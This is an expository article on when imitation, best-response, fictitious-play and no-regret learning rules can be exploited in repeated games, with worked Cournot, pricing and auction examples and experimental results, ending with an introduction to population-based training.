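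The telescoping sum shows that tit-for-tat is safe in these games. To see that it is safe only in these games, suppose the opponent plays any three actions in a loop, with tit-for-tat always one step behind. If the opponent gained anything over a full loop, it could repeat the loop and gain without limit. If it lost, it could gain by playing the loop backwards, which reverses the sign of every gap. So if tit-for-tat is essentially unbeatable, the gaps in every loop of three must add up to zero, which means that Δ(x, z) = Δ(x, y) + Δ(y, z) for any three actions. We can then choose any action r and define the rating of x as Δ(x, r), so that every gap Δ(x, y) equals the rating of x minus the rating of y.

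Duersch and colleagues show how much the two copying rules can differ in a game with three actions. The table gives the opponent's lead when the opponent chooses the row and the copier chooses the column.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **B** | −1 | 0 | −10 |
| **C** | 1 | 10 | 0 |

This game is transitive because C beats A, A beats B, and C beats B. It isn't additive, because C beats A by 1 and A beats B by 1, but C beats B by 10 rather than 2. Suppose a tit-for-tat player starts on A and the opponent keeps repeating the sequence B, C, A. The opponent loses 1 with B against A, wins 10 with C against B, and loses 1 with A against C, so it gains 8 every three rounds, without limit. A player who follows imitate-if-better can lose at most 10 in total. This happens if it starts on B and the opponent plays C, after which it switches to C and stays there because no strategy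 beats C.

The ladder on which every win is worth 1 has the same weakness. The opponent can climb from 0 to 3, gaining 3, and then drop back to 0, losing 1. Tit-for-tat copies the drop, so the opponent can repeat the cycle, and tit-for-tat loses a net 2 every four rounds.

Where tit-for-tat is safe, it keeps the two players almost level. Each group in the telescoping sum is then zero, because the copier's next action is always the opponent's last one. So D(T) equals f(x_T) − f(y_0), which is bounded in both directions. Ueda (2021), in *Unbeatable Tit-for-Tat as a Zero-Determinant Strategy*, proved that tit-for-tat forces the two players' average payoffs to be equal if and only if the game is a potential game. A zero-determinant strategy enforces a linear relationship between the players' average payoffs, whatever the opponent does.

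### The same formula in self-play research

Balduzzi and colleagues use the formula f(v) − f(w) for games between trained agents and call such games "transitive". In this sense the A, B, C game above is not transitive, even though its three strategies have a clear order. They point out that in a game with this formula it doesn't matter whom an agent trains against, because the opponent's rating is a constant subtracted from every result. Whatever improves the agent against one opponent improves it equally against all others. Similarly, every route to the top of the ladder gave the same total.

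A game is called monotonic if its result depends on the difference in ratings through a rising curve. The best-known example is the Elo system, which converts a difference in chess ratings into a probability of winning. On the usual chess scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins about 76% of the time. If we score a pair of players by the win probability minus one half, the stronger player is ahead by 0.26. An opponent who leads an imitator up ten steps of 200 points therefore gains 2.6, although the gap between any two players can't exceed 0.5. If we score by the logarithm of the odds of winning, the same game is additive, and the ten steps gain the same total as one jump of 2,000 points. The imitator behaves the same under either score because it responds only to who won, but the score determines how much each loss counts.

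A game can have a clear order of strength and still not fit the Elo formula. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, describe three players: the first narrowly beats the other two, and the second easily beats the third. Suppose the first player wins 55% of its games against each of the others, and the second wins 95% against the third. If all pairs play equally often, Elo ranks players by their average win rate, which is 55% for the first player and 70% for the second. Elo therefore ranks the second player highest, even though the first wins most of their games against each other.

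*Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (Vadori and Savani, 2023) proves that a game without ties between different players is transitive if and only if there are ratings by which the higher-rated player always wins. In an additive game, the difference between two players' ratings must also equal the score between them. If the score is win probability minus one half, an opponent can gain 0.45 by leading an imitator from the third player to the second, then 0.05 by leading it to the first. The total, 0.5, is slightly more than the largest score between any two players.

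## Other ways a copier can lose: more players, ties and the choice of whom to copy

In a finite game without a cycle, a copier can lose only a limited amount if it faces one opponent, copies that opponent, and keeps its own action after a tie. If any of these conditions changes, others can build an unlimited lead over the copier in some games without a cycle.

### A market with three firms

Duersch and colleagues give an example of a Cournot market with one imitator and two opponents. The price is 100 minus the total quantity Q, and each unit costs 10 to make, so a firm that produces q earns q(90 − Q). The imitator copies the higher-earning opponent if that opponent earned more than the imitator did. The two opponents cooperate and repeat the following four rounds.

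| Round | Quantities (imitator, opponent 1, opponent 2) | Price | Profits (imitator, opponent 1, opponent 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 22.5, 22.5 | 55 | 0, 1,012.5, 1,012.5 |
| 1 | 22.5, 0, 68 | 9.5 | −11.25, 0, −34 |
| 2 | 0, 22.5, 22.5 | 55 | 0, 1,012.5, 1,012.5 |
| 3 | 22.5, 68, 0 | 9.5 | −11.25, −34, 0 |

In round 0 the opponents together produce 45, the quantity a monopolist would choose, and each takes half of the monopoly profit of 2,025. The imitator copies them and produces 22.5 in round 1. In that round opponent 2 floods the market, which pushes the price half a unit below cost. Opponent 2 and the imitator lose money, so opponent 1 does best by producing nothing, and the imitator copies that. The opponents then have the market to themselves again, and they take turns flooding it.

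Over the four rounds each opponent earns 2 × 1,012.5 − 34 = 1,991, while the imitator loses 22.5. Each opponent's lead therefore grows by 2,013.5 every four rounds, or about 503 per round, without limit.

The same market with only two firms has no cycle. It is an additive game in which a quantity x has the rating 90x − x², so the ratings of 0, 22.5 and 68 are 0, 1,518.75 and 1,496. An imitator that starts by producing nothing can fall at most 2,025 behind in total, which happens if the opponent gets it to produce 45, the quantity with the highest rating.

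The third firm can change which of two quantities earns more. If one firm produces x and another y, their profits differ by (x − y)(90 − Q), so the larger producer earns more when the price is above cost and less when it is below. In a market with two firms, an opponent who wants the imitator to cut its output from 22.5 to 0 has to produce 0 itself, but then the price is 77.5 and the imitator earns more. With three firms, one opponent can push the price below cost while the other produces 0, which the imitator then copies.

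The plan requires the opponents to trust each other, because in round 1 opponent 2 could produce 33.75 and earn about 1,139 instead of losing 34 by following the plan. Duersch and colleagues suggest that the opponents could enforce the plan with a trigger strategy like Grim Trigger, which ends cooperation for good after one breach. They leave open whether less sophisticated opponents, such as people in an experiment, could beat an imitator.

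### Safe games with more than two players

In *Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies*, Ueda gives a condition under which imitation stays safe with any number of players. The game must be totally symmetric, meaning that all players have the same actions and swapping players only swaps their payoffs. Such a game is unexploitable if every nonempty set of actions contains at least one that earns its player at least as much as every other player whenever all players choose from that set. With two players, this condition is the same as having no cycle.

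Ueda proved that in an unexploitable game with finitely many actions, no opponent can have a higher average payoff than an imitate-if-better player in the long run. The reasoning resembles the two-player case:

1. Rank the actions as in the two-player case, each time placing one that is never outscored among those that remain.
2. In any round, consider the highest-ranked action that someone plays. Everyone else's action is ranked below it, or is the same, so nobody earns more than the player who chose it.
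3. If the imitator loses a round, its own action must therefore rank lower than this one. The imitator copies a top earner, and the player with the highest-ranked action is always among them.
4. If there are no ties for first place, the imitator moves up the ranking after each loss, so its losses must end, as they do against a single opponent.

Ties for first place complicate the last step, because the imitator then copies one of the top earners at random and may end up with a lower-ranked action. With N players, it still has at least a 1 in N − 1 chance of moving up after each loss, so it eventually moves up enough times in a row to reach an action that the opponents can't outscore. The number of losing rounds is therefore finite with probability one, and the average isn't affected.

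Ueda's example is the public goods game. Four players each decide whether to contribute 10 to a pot, which is doubled and split equally. If everyone contributes, each player ends up with 20 − 10 = 10. If one player keeps the money, the pot pays 15 to each, so that player earns 15 and the others 5. A player who doesn't contribute always ends up 10 ahead of any player who does, because everyone receives the same share of the pot. A player who never contributes therefore can't be outscored, which makes the game unexploitable.

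An imitator who starts by contributing behaves like Grim Trigger, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and stops contributing for good once somebody holds back. Each opponent can get ahead of the imitator by at most 10 in total. If all four players use this rule and care enough about the future, none of them gains by holding back, because a player who does so earns 5 more in that round and 10 less in every later round.

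The three-firm market isn't unexploitable, and two quantities are enough to show it. Suppose every firm produces either 0 or 50. If only one firm produces, the price is 50 and that firm earns 2,000, so producing nothing can be outscored. If two firms produce, the price falls to zero and each loses 500, so producing 50 can be outscored too. The opponents can use this against an imitator:

- When the imitator produces 50, opponent 1 produces nothing and opponent 2 produces 50. The imitator loses 500, opponent 1 breaks even, and the imitator copies opponent 1.
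- When the imitator produces nothing, opponent 1 produces 50 and opponent 2 produces nothing. Opponent 1 earns 2,000, and the imitator copies it again.

Opponent 1 gains 2,500 on the imitator every two rounds, while opponent 2 loses 500 to make this possible. With a single opponent, two actions are never enough for a money pump.

In exact potential games, imitation is essentially unbeatable against one opponent, but this guarantee also fails when there are more players. The Cournot market with three firms is still a potential game, as Ueda points out, yet the imitator can lose without limit.

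Ueda also proved a partial converse. If a game is not unexploitable, and players who choose different actions never earn the same payoff, then the other players can beat imitate-if-better. For two players the converse holds even in games with ties, by the money-pump theorem, but it isn't known whether it does for more than two.

### What happens after a tie

Imitate-if-better keeps its own action after a tie, and Duersch and colleagues use price competition to show how much this rule matters. Suppose two shops set whole-number prices for the same product, which costs them 10 per unit. Ten customers each buy one unit from the cheaper shop, and the shops share the customers equally if their prices are equal.

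An imitate-if-better player who starts at a price of 10 can't be beaten. An opponent who charges more sells nothing, and both shops earn zero. If the opponent charges less, it sells at a loss.

Now suppose that the copier also copies the opponent after a tie.

| Round | Opponent's price | Copier's price | Opponent's profit | Copier's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 14 | 15 | 40 | 0 |
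| 2 | 13 | 14 | 30 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 13 | 20 | 0 |
| 4 | 11 | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

In round 0 the copier sells to everyone at cost, while the opponent sells nothing. Both earn zero, and after this tie the copier raises its price to 15. The opponent then undercuts it by 1 in each round until the copier is back at 10, and the sequence starts again. The opponent gains 100 every six rounds. An imitate-if-better player who starts at 15 can also lose 100 this way, but only once, because it never raises its price after a tie.

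A copier who tosses a coin after each tie can still be exploited. The opponent can repeat its price until the copier switches, and it loses nothing by waiting because both earn zero in a tie. Each of the two ties then lasts an average of two rounds, so the opponent gains 100 every eight rounds on average instead of every six. Imitate-the-best allows either choice after a tie, so it is safe in this game only if it treats ties as imitate-if-better does.

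More generally, a copier that sometimes switches after a tie can lose without limit if the game has a closed chain of actions in which each action beats or ties the one before it, and at least one beats the one before it. In the earlier game where c beats a, b beats c, and a and b tie, such a copier loses 2 each time play goes from a to c to b and back to a. A search for cycles can include these chains by adding arrows in both directions between actions that tie.

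In additive games, imitation is essentially unbeatable however the copier treats ties. The pricing game isn't additive. A price of 10 ties with both 11 and 15, so all three would need the same rating, but 11 beats 15. A pricing game can be additive if the products differ and a shop with a higher price keeps some of its customers. In an example from Duersch and colleagues, a firm that charges x against a price of y earns (x − c)(a + by − x/2), where c is the unit cost and a and b are constants. The mixed term bxy cancels when one firm's profit is subtracted from the other's, as in the Cournot duopoly, so this market is additive and a copier can follow any of the tie rules without risking a money pump.

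### Copying a peer instead of an opponent

So far the copier has copied someone in its own match. It could also copy a peer, a player who has the same role in another match of the same game and faces different opponents. Population-based training is closer to this, since it replaces weak agents with altered copies of stronger ones.

In *Unbeatable imitation of a friend*, Ueda illustrates peer copying with two employees of a juice company. Alice decides how much apple juice to produce and Bob how much orange juice, in two markets that work nearly the same way. Alice knows little about her market, so she copies Bob, but she doesn't want to earn less than he does.

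Suppose Alice and Bob sell in separate markets, each like the earlier duopoly, in which the price is 12 minus the total quantity and production costs nothing. Both produce 4. Alice's rival produces 6, so she earns 8. Bob's rival produces 4, so he earns 16. Alice sees that Bob did better and copies his quantity, but she already produces the same amount. If the rivals keep their quantities fixed, she falls another 8 behind Bob in every round, even though nobody is trying to exploit her. If she copied her rival instead, she could fall at most 4 behind it in total, as in the earlier example.

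Ueda proved that imitate-if-better is unbeatable against a peer if and only if the payoff of each action doesn't depend on what the other players do. The same condition applies to tit-for-tat.

The condition is necessary because of situations like Alice's. If an action earns more against some replies than against others, the copier and the peer can both play it while the copier's opponents give the worse replies and the peer's give the better ones. The copier then stays behind forever because it has nothing new to copy. The condition is also sufficient. Suppose each action x always earns r(x). If the peer plays x and the copier plays y, the peer's lead in that round is r(x) − r(y). The comparison between them is therefore additive, so the peer's total lead can never exceed the largest gap between two payoffs.

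Few interesting games meet this condition, because it means the other players don't affect the copier's payoff. Ueda calls such games almost nonsense, but points out that the result is useful for a player choosing among slot machines with fixed but unknown payouts. If this player can see which machine a peer used and what it paid, copying guarantees an average payoff at least as high as the peer's.

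Exploration can help when plain copying fails. Ueda studied a version of imitate-if-better that usually copies the peer after doing worse, but with a small probability ε picks any of its actions at random. This rule is unbeatable against a peer, with probability one, if the game has an action that always gives the same payoff and no outcome gives a higher one.

| | Other player chooses d1 | Other player chooses d2 |
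|---|---|---|
| **b1** | 1 | 1 |
| **b2** | 1 | −1 |
| **b3** | −1 | 1 |

Suppose the copier and the peer both play b2, but the copier faces d2 and the peer faces d1. A plain imitator earns −1 in every round while the peer earns 1. With ε = 0.01, the copier has a 1 in 300 chance of picking b1 after each loss, and it never leaves b1 because no payoff exceeds 1. It therefore loses at most 300 rounds on average, whatever the other players do. In this case b3 would also end the losses, which cuts the average to 150 rounds. Alice's market has no quantity with a guaranteed best payoff, so the theorem doesn't limit her losses in this way.

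Ueda also found that any nontrivial game that meets the conditions above for unbeatable copying of opponents or peers has an unbeatable payoff-controlling (zero-determinant) strategy. The reverse does not hold, because a strategy that forces a player's average payoff to equal a peer's requires only two actions with fixed payoffs, one with the highest possible payoff and one with the lowest. Safe copying of a peer requires every action to have a fixed payoff.

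### Whom firms copy and how hard they compete

The choice of whom to copy also affects how much everyone earns. Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler's *Imitation* (2005, published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2007) studies a market in which three firms produce at no cost and the price is 120 minus the total quantity. If every firm produces 30, the market is in a Nash equilibrium and each firm earns 900. If every firm produces 40, the price is zero, as under perfect competition, and no firm earns anything.

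They proved that firms that copy their direct competitors end up at 40 in the long run, as in Vega-Redondo's model, while firms that copy peers in other markets end up at 30. The results assume that firms don't adjust in every round and that they occasionally make mistakes, which become very rare. They hold for many copying rules, as long as a firm never switches to an action that did worse than its own and has some chance of copying the best one.

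| Mistake | Firm that makes it earns | Its competitors earn | Peers in other markets earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm produces 40 while everyone else produces 30 | 800 | 600 | 900 |
| One firm produces 30 while everyone else produces 40 | 300 | 400 | 0 |

A firm that raises its output from 30 to 40 loses 100, but its competitors lose 300, so they see that it is ahead and copy it. Peers in other markets still earn 900 and have no reason to follow. When all firms produce 40, a firm that cuts its output earns less than its competitors but more than its peers, so only the peers copy it. Copying opponents helps a firm keep up with them but lowers everyone's profits, while copying peers leads firms towards quantities that earn more.

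Apesteguia and his co-authors then tested this with 162 people, who played for 60 rounds without being told how payoffs depended on their choices. Each person kept the same role throughout, and a computer formed new groups of three each round. After each round, some participants saw the choices and payoffs of the others in their own group, some saw those of people with the same role in other groups, and some saw both. The table compares average profits in the last 30 rounds with a simulation in which players had an 80% chance of copying the best action they saw and otherwise chose at random.

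| Who participants could observe | Average profit, people | Average profit, simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Peers | 805 | 855 |
| Both | 691 | 591 |
| Direct competitors | 605 | 205 |

Profits were in the predicted order, and the differences were statistically significant, although first-round profits were similar. The gap between the first and last groups was much smaller than in the simulation, probably because people copied less consistently. In the group that saw its competitors, people played the best action they had just observed in about 41% of cases, and in a third of cases they chose something nobody in their group had played. About a tenth of all participants behaved almost entirely like imitators. People copied more when they observed direct competitors than when they observed peers, although they didn't know whether their competitors faced the same payoffs.

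The prediction that firms copying their competitors will reach the competitive outcome depends on the firms having identical costs. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, proved that if costs differ even slightly, the market in the long run spends some of its time at every outcome in which all firms choose the same quantity. In their experiments, however, the competitive outcome was still a good predictor.

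## How copying compares with other learning rules

The experiment behind the money-pump theorem set people against five programs, each with its own learning rule. Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008), in *Rage Against the Machines*, ran it between November 2003 and March 2004, and the published version appeared in *Economic Theory* in 2010. (Dürsch is the German spelling of Duersch, and Oechssler and Schipper were co-authors here too.)

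### People against five programs

Each participant ran one of two firms in a Cournot duopoly for 40 rounds, and a program ran the other. The price was 109 minus the total quantity but never below zero, and each unit cost 1 to make.

- If both firms produce 36, the market is in Nash equilibrium and each firm earns 1,296 per round.
- If both produce 27, each earns 1,458, which is the most that two equal firms can earn.
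- If both produce 54, the price equals the cost and neither earns anything.
- If one firm always produces 54 and the other adapts to it, the second firm does best with 27. The first firm then earns 1,458 and the second 729. Economists call them the Stackelberg leader and follower.

| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| Best response | Produce whatever would have earned most against the person's last quantity |
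| Fictitious play | Produce whatever would earn most on average against all the person's past quantities |
| Imitation | Copy the person's last quantity if it earned more (imitate-if-better) |
| Reinforcement learning | Choose at random, favouring quantities that have earned a lot before, and their neighbours |
| Trial and error | Move up or down by 4 each round, and reverse direction if profit falls |

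In a pilot study, participants had guessed the rules too easily, so the researchers added noise. The first three programs chose a random quantity close to the one their rule required, with a standard deviation of 2. Trial and error moved in the wrong direction a fifth of the time, and reinforcement learning was already random. A rounding mistake also lowered the first three programs' quantities by half a unit on average, which made the imitator a little less aggressive. Participants knew they were playing a program with a fixed rule, but it was identified only by a Greek letter.

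There were 681 first-time players and 580 repeat plays. Most people played on the internet for a place on a high-score list, and 50 played in a laboratory, where they earned about 10 euros on average. Laboratory players produced 42 units on average and internet players 49. Further laboratory sessions with a fixed payment or no payment gave about the same average as the internet, so the gap came from incentives rather than location.

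The table shows average quantities in the main internet sessions.

| Program | People produced | Program produced |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | 52.0 | 27.8 |
| Trial and error | 49.0 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 47.5 | 35.7 |
| Fictitious play | 46.1 | 31.9 |
| Imitation | 46.4 | 48.4 |

Imitation was the only program that produced more than its human opponents, and the only one that earned more.

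Of the 100 highest-scoring players, 52 had played against reinforcement learning, 27 against trial and error, 21 against best response and none against the imitator. This doesn't show that imitation was hard to beat, because none of them had faced fictitious play either, and people did beat that program. The highest scorer was mostly lucky, earning 2,117 per round by responding to reinforcement learning after it had settled on quantities of around 10.

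A simulation by Dürsch and colleagues gives better evidence of deliberate exploitation. Their simulated player always knew the program's next quantity, including the noise, and chose the quantity that earned the most in that round. Repeat players earned more than this simulated player against the best-response, reinforcement-learning, and trial-and-error programs. They couldn't have known the next quantity, so they must have gained by influencing what the programs did later. They earned somewhat less than the simulated player against fictitious play and much less against imitation.

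### A four-step cycle

One participant beat the best-response program by repeating the quantities 108, 70, 54 and 42, with slight variations.

| Person produces | Program produces | Price | Person earns | Program earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 33 | 0 | −108 | −33 |
| 70 | 0 | 39 | 2,660 | 0 |
| 54 | 19 | 36 | 1,890 | 665 |
| 42 | 27 | 40 | 1,638 | 1,053 |

In the first round the person floods the market with 108 units. The program's best response is to produce nothing, so the person has the market to themselves in the next round. The person then lowers production in steps, because the program always responds to the person's previous quantity and takes three rounds to recover. Flooding is cheap because the price can't fall below zero and each unit costs only 1.

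The participant earned an average of 1,520 per round against this program, more than the 1,458 of a Stackelberg leader. In Schipper (2019), *Dynamic Exploitation of Myopic Best Response*, the best possible cycle earns 1,522, with rounded quantities of 108, 68, 54 and 41. The participant had played the program three times, and commented "tried to trick him" and then "tricked him".

Most people who beat the best-response program used the simpler method of producing at least 50 in nearly every round, which is roughly how a Stackelberg leader behaves. Against this program, 19% of first-time players and 32% of repeat players produced at least 50 in 36 or more of the 40 rounds.

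### Who leads and who follows

A best-response program assumes that its opponent will do the same thing again. If the opponent produces 54, the program produces 27 in the next round and keeps producing 27 as long as the opponent produces 54.

Fictitious play makes the same mistake, but more slowly. As long as the price stays above zero, its choice depends only on the opponent's average quantity so far. If the opponent produces 36 for ten rounds and then 54 for ten, the average is 45 and the program produces about 31. After another 20 rounds of 54, it produces about 29. In the experiment, people got ahead of this program only gradually, and its profit settled above 1,000 per round, the highest of any program. Schipper notes that a patient opponent can earn more than the Nash profit against fictitious play in this market, but the best way to do so is an open question.

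An imitator responds to a large quantity by producing more, as in the earlier duopoly. If it produces 36 and the opponent produces 54, it copies 54, and neither firm earns anything. If the opponent then cuts its output to 27, it becomes the follower, earning 729 while the imitator earns 1,458.

The opponent can't lead the imitator back to 36, because the quantity closer to 54 always earns more. The larger quantity earns more when the total is below 108, and the smaller one loses less when the total is above 108, because the price is then below cost. So an imitator without noise gets closer to 54 each time it switches, and stays there once it arrives. If it starts at 36, it can fall behind by at most 324 in total.

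An opponent who only wants a high income should therefore let the imitator keep its current output. If the imitator produces 36, the opponent does best by also producing 36, and both earn 1,296. If the imitator starts at 40, the opponent does best by producing 34 and earns 1,156, while the imitator earns 1,360.

### The price of never being beaten

The participants produced a lot, the imitation program copied them, and both sides' profits fell as the game went on. On average, people earned less than half as much against imitation as first-time players earned against best response, fictitious play, or trial and error. Even the best participant against imitation earned less than the Nash profit. Two firms producing the average quantities in the table, 46.4 and 48.4, would earn about 613 and 640.

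Some people seem to have noticed the problem. Against imitation, 16% of repeat players produced 30 or less in each of the first five rounds, compared with 1% of first-time players. These repeat players may have hoped the program would copy their low quantity, but the imitation rule did not lead it to, because it was earning more by producing more.

Part of the damage came from how people treat machines. In an earlier duopoly experiment with a similar design, people who knew they were playing other people produced 9% less than the Nash quantity on average. In this experiment, people playing against programs produced 33% more than the Nash quantity on average. Dürsch and colleagues suggest that people may care less about fairness towards a program, or expect it to be easier to fool.

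An opponent who always produces 54 shows how far apart being unbeaten and being well paid can be.

| Learner | Quantity it settles on | Its profit per round | Opponent's profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 27 | 729 | 1,458 |
| Fictitious play | approaches 27 | approaches 729 | approaches 1,458 |
| Imitation | 54 | 0 | 0 |

The best-response player earns 729 in every round but also falls another 729 behind, while the imitator keeps level and earns nothing. A firm that wants to make money would therefore rather play best responses here, and a firm that must not fall behind its rival would rather imitate. Imitators can make money against an opponent who gives way. Dürsch and colleagues mention an earlier result of Schipper's that in markets with both kinds of firm, imitators earn more than best-response players in the long run if the firms occasionally make mistakes.

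In a zero-sum game there is no such choice, because the lead Δ is always twice what the winner gains. If an opponent's total lead can never exceed 10, the copier can never lose more than 5 in total. The same holds when the payoffs always add up to another constant, except that each player also receives half of that constant per round.

### Rock-paper-scissors reverses the ranking

Imitation, otherwise the safest of these rules, is one of the worst in rock-paper-scissors, because an opponent who knows the player is imitating wins every round. No opponent can win on average against a player who chooses each of the three actions with equal probability.

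Best response and fictitious play can also be exploited. Someone who knows that the program will respond to paper with scissors can play rock next. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, proves more generally that if a rule never chooses at random, an opponent who knows the rule can work out the next action and pick the response that is worst for the learner. So the learner needs some randomness to prevent this.

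The even mixture needs no learning, but it never takes advantage of an opponent who plays badly. No-regret learning does, and in the long run it also avoids being exploited. A learner's regret is what the best single action would have earned over all the rounds so far, minus what the learner earned. Under a no-regret rule, the average regret per round goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the opponent does.

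The best-known rule of this kind is exponential weights, which also goes by the names Hedge and multiplicative weights. It adds up what each action would have earned so far, including the actions it didn't play. It then chooses action a with a probability proportional to

e^(η × U_a)

where U_a is that total and η is the learning rate. A small η makes the rule change its behaviour slowly. Fictitious play uses the same totals but always picks the action with the highest one, which makes it predictable.

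Low regret protects a player from large average losses in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the opponent has played rock, paper and scissors in shares r, p and s. Always playing rock would have earned s − p per round, paper r − s and scissors p − r. These add up to zero, so the best single action would have earned at least zero, and the learner's average loss can't be larger than its average regret. By Hartline's bound, exponential weights with a suitable learning rate loses at most about 0.04 per round on average over 10,000 rounds, while an imitator loses 1 per round.

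The same argument shows that in every zero-sum game, the learner's long-run average payoff is at least the value of the game, which is the highest average payoff a player can guarantee against any opponent. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, state the corresponding limit for the opponent, whose average payoff can exceed its own value only by an amount that becomes negligible over many rounds.

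The opponent can still gain a little. Suppose a penalty kicker knows that the goalkeeper uses exponential weights with a learning rate of 0.01. The kicker gets 1 if the keeper dives the wrong way and −1 otherwise.

1. The keeper starts by diving each way half the time. The kicker kicks left, and gains nothing on average.
2. Diving left would have earned 1 and diving right −1, so the keeper now dives left with a probability of 50.5%.
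3. The kicker kicks right and gains 0.505 − 0.495 = 0.01 on average.
4. The keeper's two totals are equal again, and the kicker starts over.

Over 10,000 kicks this adds up to 50. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that alternating plans like this work against a broad family of no-regret rules in most zero-sum games, including rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent who plays the even mixture gains nothing. If the learner sets its rate to minimize these losses, the opponent's total gain grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds only double it. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) finds that, under fairly general conditions, random errors in the learner's record of payoffs don't protect it, even if it also lowers its rate over time.

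### Exploiting no-regret learners outside zero-sum games

No-regret learning gives much weaker protection when the game isn't zero-sum. Low regret still means the learner did about as well as its best single action would have, but it no longer limits what the opponent earns.

Deng and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, an opponent can earn at least about as much per round against any no-regret learner as a Stackelberg leader. The opponent can do this by playing the leader's strategy in every round, because the learner will find its best response. In the Cournot market, a no-regret learner who faces 54 in every round ends up near 27. It has no regret because 27 is the best response to 54, but it falls behind by about 729 per round, and the total gap grows without limit.

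A leader may also do better by mixing its actions. *Intelligent Players in a Fictitious Play Framework* (Vundurthy, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with fictitious play. Each cell shows the leader's payoff first.

| | L | B | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 6, 10 | 10, 7 | 8, 2 |
| **D** | 5, 1 | 15, 8 | 7, 9 |

If both players use fictitious play, they settle on U and L, and the leader earns 6. If the leader always plays D, the learner switches to R and the leader earns 7. If the leader keeps playing U once and then D five times, R and B are equally good for the learner, which plays B if it breaks ties in the leader's favour. The leader then earns (10 + 5 × 15)/6 = 14.17 per round, and the learner earns 7.83, compared with 10 before.

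Deng and colleagues showed that an opponent can sometimes earn even more than a leader against mean-based learners, which rarely play an action whose total payoff so far is well below the best action's. Exponential weights is mean-based. In their example, the opponent chooses the row and again has the first payoff in each cell.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
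| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

A Stackelberg leader earns 0 in this game. The opponent wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but a learner who expects Bottom more than half the time prefers Middle. Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays the action with the highest total so far.

1. The opponent plays Top for 500 rounds. The learner plays Left, and the totals become 5 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right.
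2. The opponent switches to Bottom. Left loses 1 per round, so after about five rounds Right has the highest total.
3. Middle now gains 1 per round, but it starts from about −500 and needs the rest of the game to catch up. The learner plays Right for about 495 rounds, and the opponent earns 2 in each of them.

The opponent earns about 990, or almost 1 per round. The learner earns about 0, but the best single action would also have earned about 0, so the learner has almost no regret. Exponential weights would switch more gradually, but the opponent's average would still approach 1 per round in long games if the payoff of 0.01 shrinks slowly enough as the game gets longer. Imitation can't be used in this game because the players have different actions, so the learner has nothing to copy.

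The learner's mistake is to judge Middle by rounds from long before. Swap regret is a stricter measure. For each action, it takes only the rounds in which the learner played that action and measures how much more another action would have earned in them. In the example, the learner would have earned about 495 more by playing Middle whenever it played Right, so its swap regret is large. Deng and colleagues proved that if a learner's average swap regret goes to zero, an opponent can't earn more per round in the long run than a Stackelberg leader. The same limit holds against any no-regret learner with only two actions.

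Hartline describes a standard way to get low swap regret by running one copy of an ordinary no-regret rule for each action. The protection can take a long time to work, and it only stops the opponent from earning more than a leader would. In the Cournot market, such a learner still ends up as the follower of an opponent who always produces 54.

Auctions are the best-studied practical case. Hartline recounts a 2018 result that a seller can extract a buyer's entire gain from trade if the buyer chooses bids with a mean-based rule. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) gives a general method for making any standard no-regret rule resistant to manipulation in repeated auctions.

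Exploitation can also become harder when there are several learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which an opponent of two no-regret learners earns less than a Stackelberg leader would.

Finding the best plan against a no-regret learner can be difficult even for an opponent who knows the rule and all the payoffs. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, asked whether an efficient method exists for mean-based learners. In 2025 Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman proved that none exists for exponential weights unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, extended this to mean-based learners in general, showing that no efficient method can come within a small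 fixed loss per round of the best plan in every game. In zero-sum games, however, responding to the learner's current probabilities is close to the best plan.

These results concern the hardest games, and an opponent may not need the best plan. The two-phase plan in the example above is easy to find and earns almost 1 per round. An imitator is much easier to exploit optimally than a learner using exponential weights, because its next action depends only on the last round. The opponent has to track one action instead of a running total for each of the learner's actions.

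## What population-based training copies

Population-based training (PBT) trains many neural networks at once and periodically replaces a weak one with an altered copy of a strong one. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, by Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind (2017), introduced it to solve a practical problem unrelated to games. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training in turn depends on hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. Good hyperparameters are hard to guess, and the best values often change during training.

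### Train, score, copy, perturb

Each member of the population starts with its own random weights and hyperparameters, and then repeats four steps.

1. **Train.** The member updates its weights by ordinary learning.
2. **Score.** In the experiments with reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards by trial and error, the score was the average reward over the last ten episodes.
3. **Copy.** After 1 to 10 million steps of play, the member compares its score with the others. If it is in the bottom 20%, it picks a random member of the top 20% and copies its weights and hyperparameters.
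4. **Perturb.** The copier multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random, and goes back to training.

The result of training is the member with the highest score at the end. Under an alternative rule, a member copies one randomly chosen peer only if a statistical test shows that the peer scored higher.

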